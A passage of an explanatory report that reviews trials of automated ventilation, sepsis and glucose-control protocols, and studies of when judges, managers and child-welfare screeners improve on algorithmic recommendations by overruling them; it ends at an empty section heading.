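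Another large trial, reported in *Proportional-Assist Ventilation for Minimizing the Duration of Mechanical Ventilation* (Bosma and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. It tested a ventilator mode that helps in proportion to the patient's own effort. At 23 hospitals, 573 patients who were not yet ready to come off the ventilator were randomised to this mode or to ordinary pressure support. Weaning took a median of 7.3 days with the proportional mode and 6.8 days with pressure support. Staff still chose the proportion of help, so the machine did not carry out a whole protocol, but the 2015 review had counted an earlier trial of this mode as automated. Both groups had the same daily check for readiness and the same breathing trials. When staff check for readiness every day, how the ventilator delivers support may make little difference to how soon patients come off.

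Adding ACTiVE to the Cochrane average would not settle the disagreement. Rose and colleagues used a random-effects model, which gives each trial a weight of

1 / (s² + τ²)

where s² is the variance due to chance within that trial and τ² is the variance of the true effects between trials. Suppose that τ² is 0.06, and that s² is 0.10 for a trial of 40 patients and 0.003 for a trial of 1,200. The weights are then about 6 and 16, so the larger trial has 30 times as many patients but only about two and a half times the weight. This is reasonable for estimating the average effect across many kinds of hospital and machine. A hospital that already runs a careful protocol and is considering INTELLiVENT-ASV would learn more from ACTiVE alone.

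### Similar results for less work

A machine that does only as well as attentive staff could still be worth having, because attentive staff are scarce. *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation* covered 24 patients with severe lung injury. Staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments per patient in 48 hours with the closed loop and 17 without it. If each adjustment takes two minutes, the closed loop saves about 15 minutes per patient per day, or five hours a day in a unit with 20 such patients. The saving would be smaller for patients with healthier lungs, who need fewer adjustments.

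Adjusting the ventilator is only part of the work, so counting adjustments does not show whether a nurse can safely look after a second patient. In the crossover trial *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*, staff intervened less often with the closed loop but had more and longer alarms about oxygen. *Comparative analysis of fully automated vs conventional ventilation*, a trial in patients recovering from heart surgery, found similar numbers of critical alarms with either method. The systematic review *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes* concludes that the effect on workload needs more research.

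Finding no benefit also doesn't show that two treatments are equally good. To show that, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new treatment could be and still be acceptable, then check that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. Botta and colleagues designed ACTiVE to test whether the closed loop was better. Its results are consistent with an extra 1.4 days on the ventilator among survivors, and with a death rate anywhere from 14% lower to 25% higher. The Bottom Line's claim that the trial "establishes safety" is therefore too strong, although there was no clear sign of harm.

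Closed-loop patients did better on some safety measures. Severe shortage of oxygen affected 16.0% of them, compared with 21.1% of the other patients, and 14.4% needed rescue treatments, most often being turned face down, compared with 20.3%. Neither difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. The machine also kept patients' breathing within the recommended ranges more of the time, but that comparison covered only 13% of patients, and this did not lead to earlier removal of the breathing tube or fewer deaths.

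The case for closed-loop ventilation is therefore strongest in hospitals with too few skilled staff, but ACTiVE did not test it there. Both of its groups had enough people nearby to notice a problem and take over. A hospital that bought the machines to employ fewer nurses would be changing both the ventilation and the staffing. To find out whether that is safe, researchers would have to compare closed-loop ventilation with fewer staff against conventional ventilation with the usual number.

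### Advice from machine learning

SmartCare and INTELLiVENT-ASV follow rules that their designers wrote down. Researchers have also trained many machine-learning models to predict whether an extubation will succeed, but they have hardly begun to test what happens to patients when physicians receive the predictions. *Machine learning models predicting extubation success in mechanically ventilated patients* (Bakos, Szabó and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 studies with 76 models, and every study measured the models' accuracy retrospectively.

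The models look accurate on past data. Bakos and colleagues measured accuracy by the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient whose extubation succeeded than to one whose extubation failed. A coin toss would get 0.5. The best model in each study averaged 0.90 and the breathing index only 0.58, but the interval for the index was so wide, from 0.19 to 0.89, that the comparison means little. Choosing the best of several models after seeing the results also inflates the models' average, and only five studies tested a model on data from elsewhere.

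As with Namen's data on neurosurgical patients, researchers can check the models' predictions only for patients whose tubes physicians removed. A model could predict very well for these patients and still be wrong about patients whom physicians kept on the ventilator unnecessarily, who might gain most from a second opinion.

A trial of an automated alert comes closest to a test with patient outcomes, although the alert came after extubation and may not have involved machine learning. *Identification and prevention of extubation failure* reports the trial, which randomised 234 adults at one hospital. Respiratory therapists used either their standard assessment or an alert from continuous monitoring to decide who needed extra care after extubation. An earlier manuscript of the study, *Extubation Failure Management using Automated Monitoring System* (2022), reports that the alert saved therapists'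 time, with no significant difference in outcomes or cost.

A trial under way in Canada is testing Extubation Advisor, a tool that gives advice before extubation. It predicts the risk of failure partly from how much the patient's breathing rate varies. The University of Ottawa's *Turning ICU monitoring data into decision support for ventilation care* reports that a study of more than 700 patients at ten centres found low variability to be the best predictor of failure. *Liberation from mechanical ventilation using Extubation Advisor Decision Support (LEADS)* (Burns, Allan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the Canadian trial. The trial is a pilot with a target of 200 patients, and according to MedPath's *Liberation From Mechanical Ventilation Using Extubation Advisor Decision Support*, its main aim is to find out whether each hospital can recruit one or two patients a month. The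 researchers hope to run a larger trial afterwards to test whether the advice helps patients.

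## What happens when a protocol is followed faithfully but its content is wrong?

Most weaning protocols that failed made no difference because staff already gave good care, missed steps, or could not act on the result. Other intensive care protocols have raised death rates even though staff followed them correctly.

A protocol fails in execution when its instructions would help patients but staff don't carry them out. It fails in content when staff do carry them out and patients fare no better, or worse, than they would have otherwise. If following a rule changes a patient's risk of death by *d*, and staff follow it for a share *a* of patients, the death rate changes by

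*a* × *d*

Training and reminders, the usual remedies for poor execution, raise *a*, the share of patients for whom staff follow the rule. This saves lives if the rule lowers the risk of death and causes more deaths if the rule raises it. Poor execution can also make a rule's harm harder to detect. Suppose a rule adds 2.6 percentage points to the risk of death, but staff follow it for only 30% of patients. The death rate then rises by about 0.8 points. The number of patients needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so a trial would need about 11 times as many patients to find the harm as it would if staff always followed the rule.

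### Tight blood-sugar control

Serious illness raises blood sugar even in people without diabetes, and patients with high levels die more often. In 2001, Van den Berghe and colleagues tested whether lowering those levels to normal with insulin could save lives. They randomised 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium, and aimed for 80 to 110 milligrams per decilitre in the treated group. *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients* reported that deaths in hospital fell by 34% and bloodstream infections by 46%. A second trial, with 1,200 medical patients at the same hospital, found fewer complications but no clear reduction in deaths.

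Many professional organisations recommended tight glucose control mainly because of these two trials, and hospitals adopted it fairly quickly, according to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, the plan for a later pooled analysis. *Quantity Over Quality*, a review of hospital quality measures, reports that an American programme for improving surgical care also made tight control a recommended measure. Non-surgical units then began using it too, although the trial that had shown fewer deaths included only surgical patients.

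Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009) reported the large test, a trial known as NICE-SUGAR, in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*. They randomised 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals to a blood glucose target of 81 to 108 or a target of 180 or less. Staff in both groups adjusted the insulin with an algorithm on a secure website, so the trial compared two versions of a rule, not a rule with physicians' judgement. Almost all patients (99.5%) received their assigned treatment.

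Within 90 days, 27.5% of the patients under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% of the others. The difference of 2.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.4 to 4.8) means one extra death for every 38 patients treated this way. Blood sugar fell to a dangerously low level in 6.8% of patients under tight control and 0.5% of the others. Low blood sugar is the obvious possible cause of the extra deaths, but Finfer and colleagues did not design the trial to find the mechanism.

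A defender of tight control could still argue that the protocol was poorly executed, since blood sugar in the tight group averaged 115, slightly above the target range. The patients also got most of their calories through the gut, whereas many in the earlier trials were fed mainly through a vein. Feeding sugar into a vein raises blood sugar, so the insulin in Leuven may have partly corrected a problem that the feeding had caused.

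The Leuven team tested both objections in a trial published in 2023, with 9,230 patients at three Belgian hospitals. No patient received early intravenous feeding, and a better algorithm limited dangerously low blood sugar to about 1% of patients under tight control. Within 90 days, 10.5% of patients under tight control had died, compared with 10.1% of those with a much looser target, a difference well within chance. Tight control also did not shorten intensive care. When staff can hit the target safely, it seems to do little harm but also no good. Execution and content are hard to separate here, because a target that most hospitals can't reach without causing dangerous lows is badly chosen.

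### Early goal-directed therapy

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure also stays dangerously low. Early goal-directed therapy was a protocol for the first six hours of treatment, which Mansoor, Ghassan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department*, set out as follows:

1. Staff give fluid into a vein until the pressure in the large veins near the heart reaches 8 to 12 millimetres of mercury.
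2. If blood pressure is still too low, they add drugs that raise it.
3. They measure how much oxygen is left in the blood returning to the heart. If its saturation is below 70%, they transfuse red blood cells, and if that fails they give dobutamine, a drug that makes the heart pump harder.

Rivers and colleagues tested the protocol in one American emergency department and reported a large benefit in *Early goal-directed therapy in the treatment of severe sepsis and septic shock* (2001). According to Cabrera and Pinsky's *Management of septic shock* (2015), American and European specialist societies recommended it from 2004, mainly because of this one trial. Three much larger trials followed a decade later.

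| Trial | Patients | Deaths with the protocol | Deaths under usual care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivers, one hospital in Detroit (2001) | 263 | 30.5% | 46.5% |
| ProCESS, 31 American hospitals (2014) | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% |
| ARISE, 51 hospitals, mainly in Australia and New Zealand (2014) | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| ProMISe, 56 English hospitals (2015) | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% |

The Detroit figures are for deaths in hospital, those from ProCESS are for deaths in hospital within 60 days, and those from the other two trials are for all deaths within 90 days. ProCESS also had a third group, whose simpler protocol didn't require a catheter in a central vein, and 18.2% of those patients died. *Early, Goal-Directed Therapy for Septic Shock* (Rowan, Angus and colleagues, 2017) pooled the three later trials and found that 24.9% of patients had died within 90 days under the protocol and 25.4%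 under usual care. The protocol patients spent slightly longer in intensive care (5.3 days against 4.9), and their treatment cost more.

By the time of the later trials, usual care probably already included much of the protocol. Patients in the usual care group of ProCESS received an average of 4.4 litres of fluid, about half of it before randomisation. That is close to the 4.9 litres that the protocol patients in Detroit received in six hours (Gupta, Hartigan and colleagues, 2015, *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock*). In ARISE, patients in both groups typically received antibiotics within about 70 minutes of arrival. Patients in the later trials also seem to have needed the protocol's final steps less often. Staff transfused 64% of the protocol patients in Detroit, but only 9 to 14% of those in the later trials.

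Rowan and colleagues found no benefit from the full protocol among the sickest patients, or in hospitals whose usual care involved less fluid or fewer blood pressure drugs. This counts against the idea that the protocol still helps wherever usual care is weak. But even those hospitals had recognised their patients' shock early enough to enrol them in a trial, so the results don't show what the protocol would do where staff miss shock.

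The Detroit trial tested a package and could not show which parts worked, but guidelines recommended all of it. Prompt recognition and treatment probably helped. The central vein measurements, and the treatments that depended on them, added expense but no benefit that the later trials could detect.

### A sepsis protocol in Zambia

A related protocol did far worse at a 1,500-bed hospital in Zambia. In *Effect of an Early Resuscitation Protocol on In-hospital Mortality*, Andrews, Semler and colleagues (2017) randomised 212 adults with sepsis and low blood pressure, and analysed 209. The protocol called for two litres of fluid within an hour and up to two more over the next four hours. If blood pressure stayed low, staff added dopamine, the only suitable drug available. Physicians treated the other patients as they saw fit, most often ordering three litres over 24 hours.

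Of the protocol patients, 48.1% died in hospital, compared with 33.0% of those under usual care, or about one extra death for every seven patients treated under the protocol. The trial was small, so the size of the harm is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 2 to 28 percentage points), but a larger trial in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania had already found that rapid fluids raised mortality in children with severe infections.

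Staff had largely followed the protocol. Patients treated under it received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid in the first six hours, compared with 2.0 litres under usual care. But these patients differed from those in Detroit. About 90% had HIV, most were malnourished, and many had tuberculosis. Andrews and colleagues think the rapid infusion may have filled their lungs with fluid. In a rich country a ventilator can keep such a patient alive, but 208 of the 209 patients were on ordinary wards without one.

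As a safety check, the protocol required staff to stop the fluid if the veins in the neck swelled beyond a set height, if oxygen saturation fell, or if breathing quickened. Swollen neck veins were meant to be the sign of too much fluid, but staff stopped because of them in only 9% of protocol patients, compared with 30% for worsening breathing. For many patients, the warning came only after their lungs were affected.

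Lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, fell more in the protocol group than under usual care. A physician who followed lactate for those six hours would have wrongly thought that the protocol was working.

### A more flexible sepsis protocol

ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, published in 2025, tested a protocol that adjusts treatment for septic shock to each patient's response. Staff pressed on a fingertip and timed how long the colour took to return, a sign of how well blood is reaching the tissues. If the colour returned too slowly, they used blood pressure readings, tests of whether more fluid would help, and ultrasound of the heart to choose the next treatment. The researchers analysed 1,467 patients at 86 hospitals in 19 countries.

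The trial compared protocol patients with usual care patients in pairs, first on survival, then on time spent needing organ support, and then on time in hospital. The protocol patient did better in 48.9% of the comparisons and the usual care patient in 42.1%, a ratio of 1.16 (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.33). Deaths within 28 days were almost identical, at 26.5% and 26.6%, so the advantage came mainly from shorter organ support. As in the weaning trials, staff knew which patients were on the protocol and decided when to end that support, which could have exaggerated the benefit.

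The result is modest evidence for protocols that respond to the patient. It doesn't show that the flexibility itself helped, because the protocol also required staff to examine each patient about every hour.

### A rule that physicians followed too little

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) makes the lungs stiff and fills parts of them with fluid. Physicians used to ventilate these patients with large breaths to keep their blood gases close to normal. In a trial published in 2000, the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, randomised 861 patients to breaths of 6 or 12 millilitres per kilogram of the body weight predicted from their height, which is 420 or 840 millilitres at a predicted weight of 70 kilograms. Of the patients given large breaths, 39.8% died, compared with 31.0% of those given small ones, a difference of about one life for every 11 patients.

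The network stopped the trial early because of the benefit, so the true effect may be smaller. Critics also objected that 12 millilitres was more than many physicians were using by then. Like NICE-SUGAR, the trial compared two rules and did not measure how much the better one would improve on a careful physician's own choice.

In the first days, patients on small breaths had lower oxygen levels than those on large ones, so the blood tests made the deadlier treatment look better, as the lactate results did in Zambia. Many physicians never fully adopted the rule. In a survey of intensive care units in 50 countries, published in 2016, fewer than two-thirds of ARDS patients on ventilators received breaths of 8 millilitres per kilogram or less. Clinicians had recognised only about 60% of ARDS cases, so many of these patients missed out because nobody had realised that the rule applied to them.

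Many hospitals adopted tight glucose control quickly, but some physicians held back, which probably protected patients. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* reports that intensive care units in the two countries had not adopted it before 2009, despite the recommendations. Clinicians had sensible reasons, including the danger of low blood sugar and doubts about whether the Leuven results would hold elsewhere. But nobody could have worked out from their reluctance alone which of the two rules was harmful.

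### Why trials find what physicians miss

Nobody at the bedside could have seen the harm that NICE-SUGAR found. Suppose a unit treats 500 such patients a year and switches to tight control. At the death rates in the trial, about 125 patients would die in the year before the switch and 138 in the year after. But the difference between two years' deaths has a standard deviation of about

√(2 × 500 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 14

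even if nothing changes, so 13 extra deaths would look like an ordinary bad year. They might not show up at all, because hospital mortality in Australia and New Zealand was falling throughout this period for other reasons. A unit that adopted the harmful rule could have seen its results improve and given the rule the credit.

Physicians could see each patient's blood sugar, which looked better. They could learn little from an individual death, because about a quarter of these patients died under either target. A randomised trial can detect the harm because it compares thousands of similar patients treated over the same months, and it is easier to run on a rule than on judgement. Everyone who follows a mistaken rule makes the same mistake, so other hospitals with similar patients can learn what to change from a result in 42 hospitals. If each physician had chosen a different target, as many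 patients might have died without anyone being able to trace the deaths to a cause.

Counting physicians' overrides might give an earlier warning that a protocol is wrong. In NICE-SUGAR, physicians withdrew 115 patients from tight glucose control and 48 from the looser target. By the usual statistical tests, that difference is much clearer than the difference in deaths. But it may only reflect physicians' existing distrust, and they might have withdrawn just as many patients from ventilation with small breaths.

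Once researchers had found the harm, specialists corrected the rule quickly. *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients*, a Brazilian position statement, notes that American specialists changed their recommended range to 140 to 180 in 2009, the year of the trial. But researchers had taken eight years from the first Leuven trial to find the harm, and any hospital that adopted the rule in the meantime applied it to patient after patient.

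A faulty protocol is harder to correct when nobody knows which instruction causes the harm. An earlier trial of a sepsis protocol at the same Zambian hospital had stopped early because of possible harm to patients with low oxygen and very fast breathing. Andrews and colleagues therefore excluded such patients from their own trial, but deaths still rose. Their protocol combined rapid fluids, dopamine and blood transfusions, so the trial can't establish how much each contributed. Fluids are the most likely cause, but dopamine may have added to the harm.

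## When does letting an expert overrule an algorithm improve decisions?

An expert who overrules an algorithm can correct an error, spoil a correct answer, or replace one wrong answer with another. Overrides improve decisions only if the corrections do more good than the spoiled answers do harm. The overall accuracy of the expert and the algorithm doesn't show whether they do, because the expert chooses which cases to overrule. Similarly, the number of patients whom physicians withdrew from tight glucose control in NICE-SUGAR doesn't show whether the withdrawals helped.

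### Errors fixed and answers spoiled

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer overrules 80 of its answers, fixing 25 errors, spoiling 50 correct answers and replacing 5 wrong answers with other wrong answers. The number of correct answers falls to 900 + 25 − 50 = 875. Another reviewer overrules only 20 of the AI's answers, fixing 13 errors and spoiling 5 correct answers, which raises the number from 900 to 908.

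The busier reviewer was right in 31% of the 80 cases they overruled, while the AI was right in 63%. The more selective reviewer was right in 65% of the 20 cases they overruled, while the AI was right in 25%. Since the AI was right in 90% of all cases, the selective reviewer must have found cases in which it was unusually weak. Someone who picked cases to overrule at random would have to be right more than 90% of the time to improve on the AI. A reviewer who would get only 800 cases right working alone can still improve on the AI by overruling it in 20 well-chosen cases.

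So far, every error has counted equally. Now suppose that each AI error the reviewer fails to correct leaves a serious illness untreated, while each correct answer the reviewer changes to a wrong one leads only to an unnecessary test. Suppose also that the untreated illness is ten times as harmful as the test.

| Who decides | Right answers | AI errors that remain | Correct answers spoiled | Total harm, all errors equal | Total harm, remaining AI errors count tenfold |
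| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 900 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer who overrules 80 | 875 | 75 | 50 | 125 | 800 |
| Reviewer who overrules 20 | 908 | 87 | 5 | 92 | 875 |

The busier reviewer goes from worst to best. In general, if a reviewer fixes *f* errors and spoils *s* correct answers, and a remaining AI error is *w* times as harmful as a spoiled answer, the overrides help when

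*w* × *f* > *s*

The busier reviewer therefore improves on the AI alone when *w* is above 2, but beats the selective reviewer only when *w* is above 3.75, where the 12 extra errors fixed outweigh the 45 extra answers spoiled. If a spoiled answer were instead ten times as harmful as a remaining error, even the selective reviewer would do more harm than good, since 5 spoiled answers would do as much harm as 50 remaining errors, and only 13 errors were fixed.

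### The outcome nobody sees

Researchers can easily do these sums for invented reviewers but not for real ones, because they rarely know what would have happened under the other decision. If a judge overrules an algorithm to release a defendant, researchers can check whether the defendant returned to court, but if the judge overrules it to detain someone, they can't observe how that person would have behaved if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) call this the selective labels problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. Similarly, when the neurosurgeons left breathing tubes in place, nobody could observe how those patients would have done without them.

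Leaving out the unseen cases doesn't solve the problem. Judges presumably try to detain the people who seem most dangerous, so those they release are not a fair sample of everyone the algorithm would have released.

Ben-Michael and colleagues get round part of the problem by randomising whether the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges decide 1,000 cases with the recommendation and 1,000 without it:

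- With the recommendation, they release 800 defendants, of whom 120 offend and 680 don't.
- Without it, they release 750 defendants, of whom 115 offend and 635 don't.

Let *N* be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows *N*, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups. Judges with the recommendation needlessly detain *N* − 680 people and release 120 who offend, for a total of *N* − 560 errors. Judges without it needlessly detain *N* − 635 and release 115 who offend, for a total of *N* − 520. The recommendation therefore prevents 40 errors, whatever *N* is.

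This method compares judges who have advice with judges who don't. It can't show exactly how well the algorithm would do alone, because the algorithm never decides cases by itself. To compare judges with the algorithm alone, researchers have mostly relied on chance events, such as which judge was on duty.

### Managers and judges who did worse than the algorithm

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. The test, an online questionnaire, rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed, since half left within 99 days and the firms paid for weeks of training.

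The test improved retention, with workers hired after its introduction staying about 25% longer than similar workers hired without it. Hoffman and colleagues then looked at what happened when 445 managers overruled the test, which rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. They counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. They then divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible for those applicants. For example, if 10 greens and 10 yellows apply for 5 jobs and the manager hires 4 greens and 1 yellow, there are 6 exceptions, because the yellow was chosen over 6 greens. Hiring 5 yellows and no greens would have produced the maximum of 5 × 10 = 50, so the exception rate is 6/50, or 12%.

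Managers overruled the test at an average rate of 22%. When a manager's rate was one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, their hires stayed 6 to 7% less time, even compared with those of managers at the same location. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have made better hires.

Hoffman and colleagues also partly addressed the unseen-outcome problem. Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired a month or more later, so the researchers could compare their time in the job with that of the lower-rated person hired first. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison may make the test look better than it is, because applicants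 who eventually got a job were probably better than those who never did.

There are other reasons for caution. The data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions were cases in which the green applicants had turned the job down. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs. Managers might also have been choosing people who would work faster but leave sooner. Data on output per hour, available for about a quarter of the workers, showed no sign of this. The work was also simple and solitary, and the managers usually didn't supervise the people they hired. A surgeon choosing a colleague may know much more than these managers did about things a questionnaire can't capture.

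A study of bail judges found a similar result. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 decisions by 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant on age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. By law, they were to consider only whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, outcomes that Angelova and colleagues call misconduct.

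A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest scores.

To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues needed to know how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was on duty, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so few of their defendants' outcomes were unknown. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

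At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. The finding about the algorithm is fairly robust. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse. When they counted serious crimes more heavily than missed court dates, 91% did worse.

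The comparison with random choice is less certain. Misconduct was 15.9% among the 83% of defendants whom judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so judges were detaining safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point. If the true rate is one point higher, the figure for detained defendants rises to about 15%, and the judges' choices look about as good as random ones.

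Medicine may have the same problem. Angelova and colleagues cite research on physicians who departed from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In that research, measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the departures.

### When the algorithm's threshold is wrong

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge did better than the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed about 1,900 bail hearings there. The hearings came from an experiment that *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first real-world randomised trial of giving judges risk scores. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge saw scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool based on age and criminal history, along with a recommendation either to release the person without payment or to require cash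 bail.

The judge's decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it, and in about 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not change the judge's error rate. Because some outcomes couldn't be observed, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range of results that the algorithm could have produced alone. Its error rate would have been higher than the judge's for both missed court dates and new violent crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results, though a test published in 2024 provides little evidence about current models.

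The Dane County result need not contradict the one from Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the judge or the algorithm was better at ranking defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the judge received them, including the risk threshold for recommending cash bail. That threshold was stricter than the judge's. In the cases decided without advice, the tool would have recommended cash bail for 36.5% of people, while the judge required it for 25.2%. Most of the algorithm's extra errors were recommendations of cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

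An algorithm can therefore rank people better than a judge and still recommend worse decisions, if its designers set the threshold wrongly. A judge who overrules it towards leniency is then correcting the threshold, not the ranking. The county could make the same correction in every case by raising the threshold. Whether it should do so depends on the harm weights, because a stricter threshold looks better the more a missed crime counts relative to a needless demand for money.

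### Goals that the algorithm does not share

Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing shows how hard it can be to judge whether an override was right. From 2002, the state used a risk score to identify the 25% of eligible nonviolent offenders least likely to reoffend, and recommended that courts divert them from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were almost equally risky, so any difference in their sentences was probably due to the recommendation.

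Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score clearly influenced judges, but they still diverted fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion. Overall, the score did not change the share of offenders locked up, and Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable change in the rate of reoffending.

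Some of the overrides had little to do with predicting crime. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. Young people reoffend more, so this leniency looks like an error if the only goal is to prevent crime, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because young people are less responsible for what they do and often grow out of crime. After the score was introduced, young defendants' chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall. A legislature would have to decide whether that reduction was worth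 longer sentences for young defendants.

Judges also departed from the tool in less defensible ways. Among defendants whom the tool had not recommended for diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white ones with the same score and recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac also found no sign that judges departed from the score because they were better at spotting risk. They built their own risk score from the recorded facts, and it did not predict which recommendations judges would reject.

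Reviewers may also weigh errors by the consequences for themselves. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. A recommendation can reduce those consequences because the judge can point to it if things go wrong. This may explain why Albright found, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, that lenient recommendations made bail judges 30 to 40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases.

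Public scrutiny can make experts overrule an algorithm less often without clearly improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to their usual habits shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

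### Information that the algorithm lacks

An expert can improve on an algorithm's ranking only by using the recorded facts better or by knowing something else that matters. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in the courts, separates useful information that is available to judges but not to algorithms from noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness. Judges can struggle to tell the two apart because both can feel like insight.

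A technical fault in a scoring system used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to observe experts who had useful information. Screeners there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In 2016 the county introduced an algorithm that used public records to give each call a score from 1 to 20. Staff later discovered that the system had been misreading some of the records, often as zeros, which made some scores too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what the screeners had done.

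Screeners had not simply ignored the tool. Before its introduction they investigated 58% of the calls that would have received its highest-risk label, and afterwards 71%. But they did not follow the wrong scores blindly:

- **Scores that were too low.** Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others.
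- **Scores that were too high.** Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call labelled highest-risk. They investigated 66% of all calls with this label, but 57% of those that had it by mistake.

The screeners' choices also look sound when judged by the services families were offered, not just by the corrected score. Among the families they visited in the 11 to 15 range, social workers offered services in more than half of the cases with scores that were too low and in 15% of the others. Nobody visited the families whose calls the screeners dismissed, so we can't tell how many of them would have been offered services.

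The screeners could succeed because they were well placed to avoid the kind of errors the algorithm made. They had heard the call, they could look up the same public records, correctly displayed, on another screen, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. They may never have noticed that a score was wrong. Screeners who formed their own view of the family and gave the score only some weight would have produced the same pattern.

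The result is encouraging, but it shows only that people can catch errors in an algorithm's inputs when they can see the true inputs themselves. It does not show that they can tell when a correctly calculated prediction will turn out wrong, which is what the bail judges were trying to do. Even in Allegheny County, screeners investigated more than half of the calls wrongly labelled highest-risk. Except on calls with the highest displayed scores, they showed little sign of adjusting for scores that were too high.

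De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a similar study from Maryland, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly light ones for violent offences. Experts may therefore catch errors in one direction and miss them in the other, and which direction they miss can vary between jobs.

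Bail judges had extra information too, but most of it didn't help them. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included the facts the algorithm used and others, such as the defendant's address and details of the alleged crime. Angelova and colleagues split the judges into those who performed best relative to the algorithm and the rest. Both groups overruled it about equally often and for similar kinds of defendants, judging by the recorded facts.

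Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone, much as Goldberg had modelled his psychologists, to find out what the extra information added. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so their extra information was useful. The weaker judges did worse than the model, which suggests that the extra information had mainly made them inconsistent.

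The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from court staff, such as a threat to a victim. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they put more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. If a court added most of these useful facts to the algorithm, the expert's remaining advantage would be knowing facts too rare or too hard to record, such as the broken leg.

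### Telling good reviewers from bad ones

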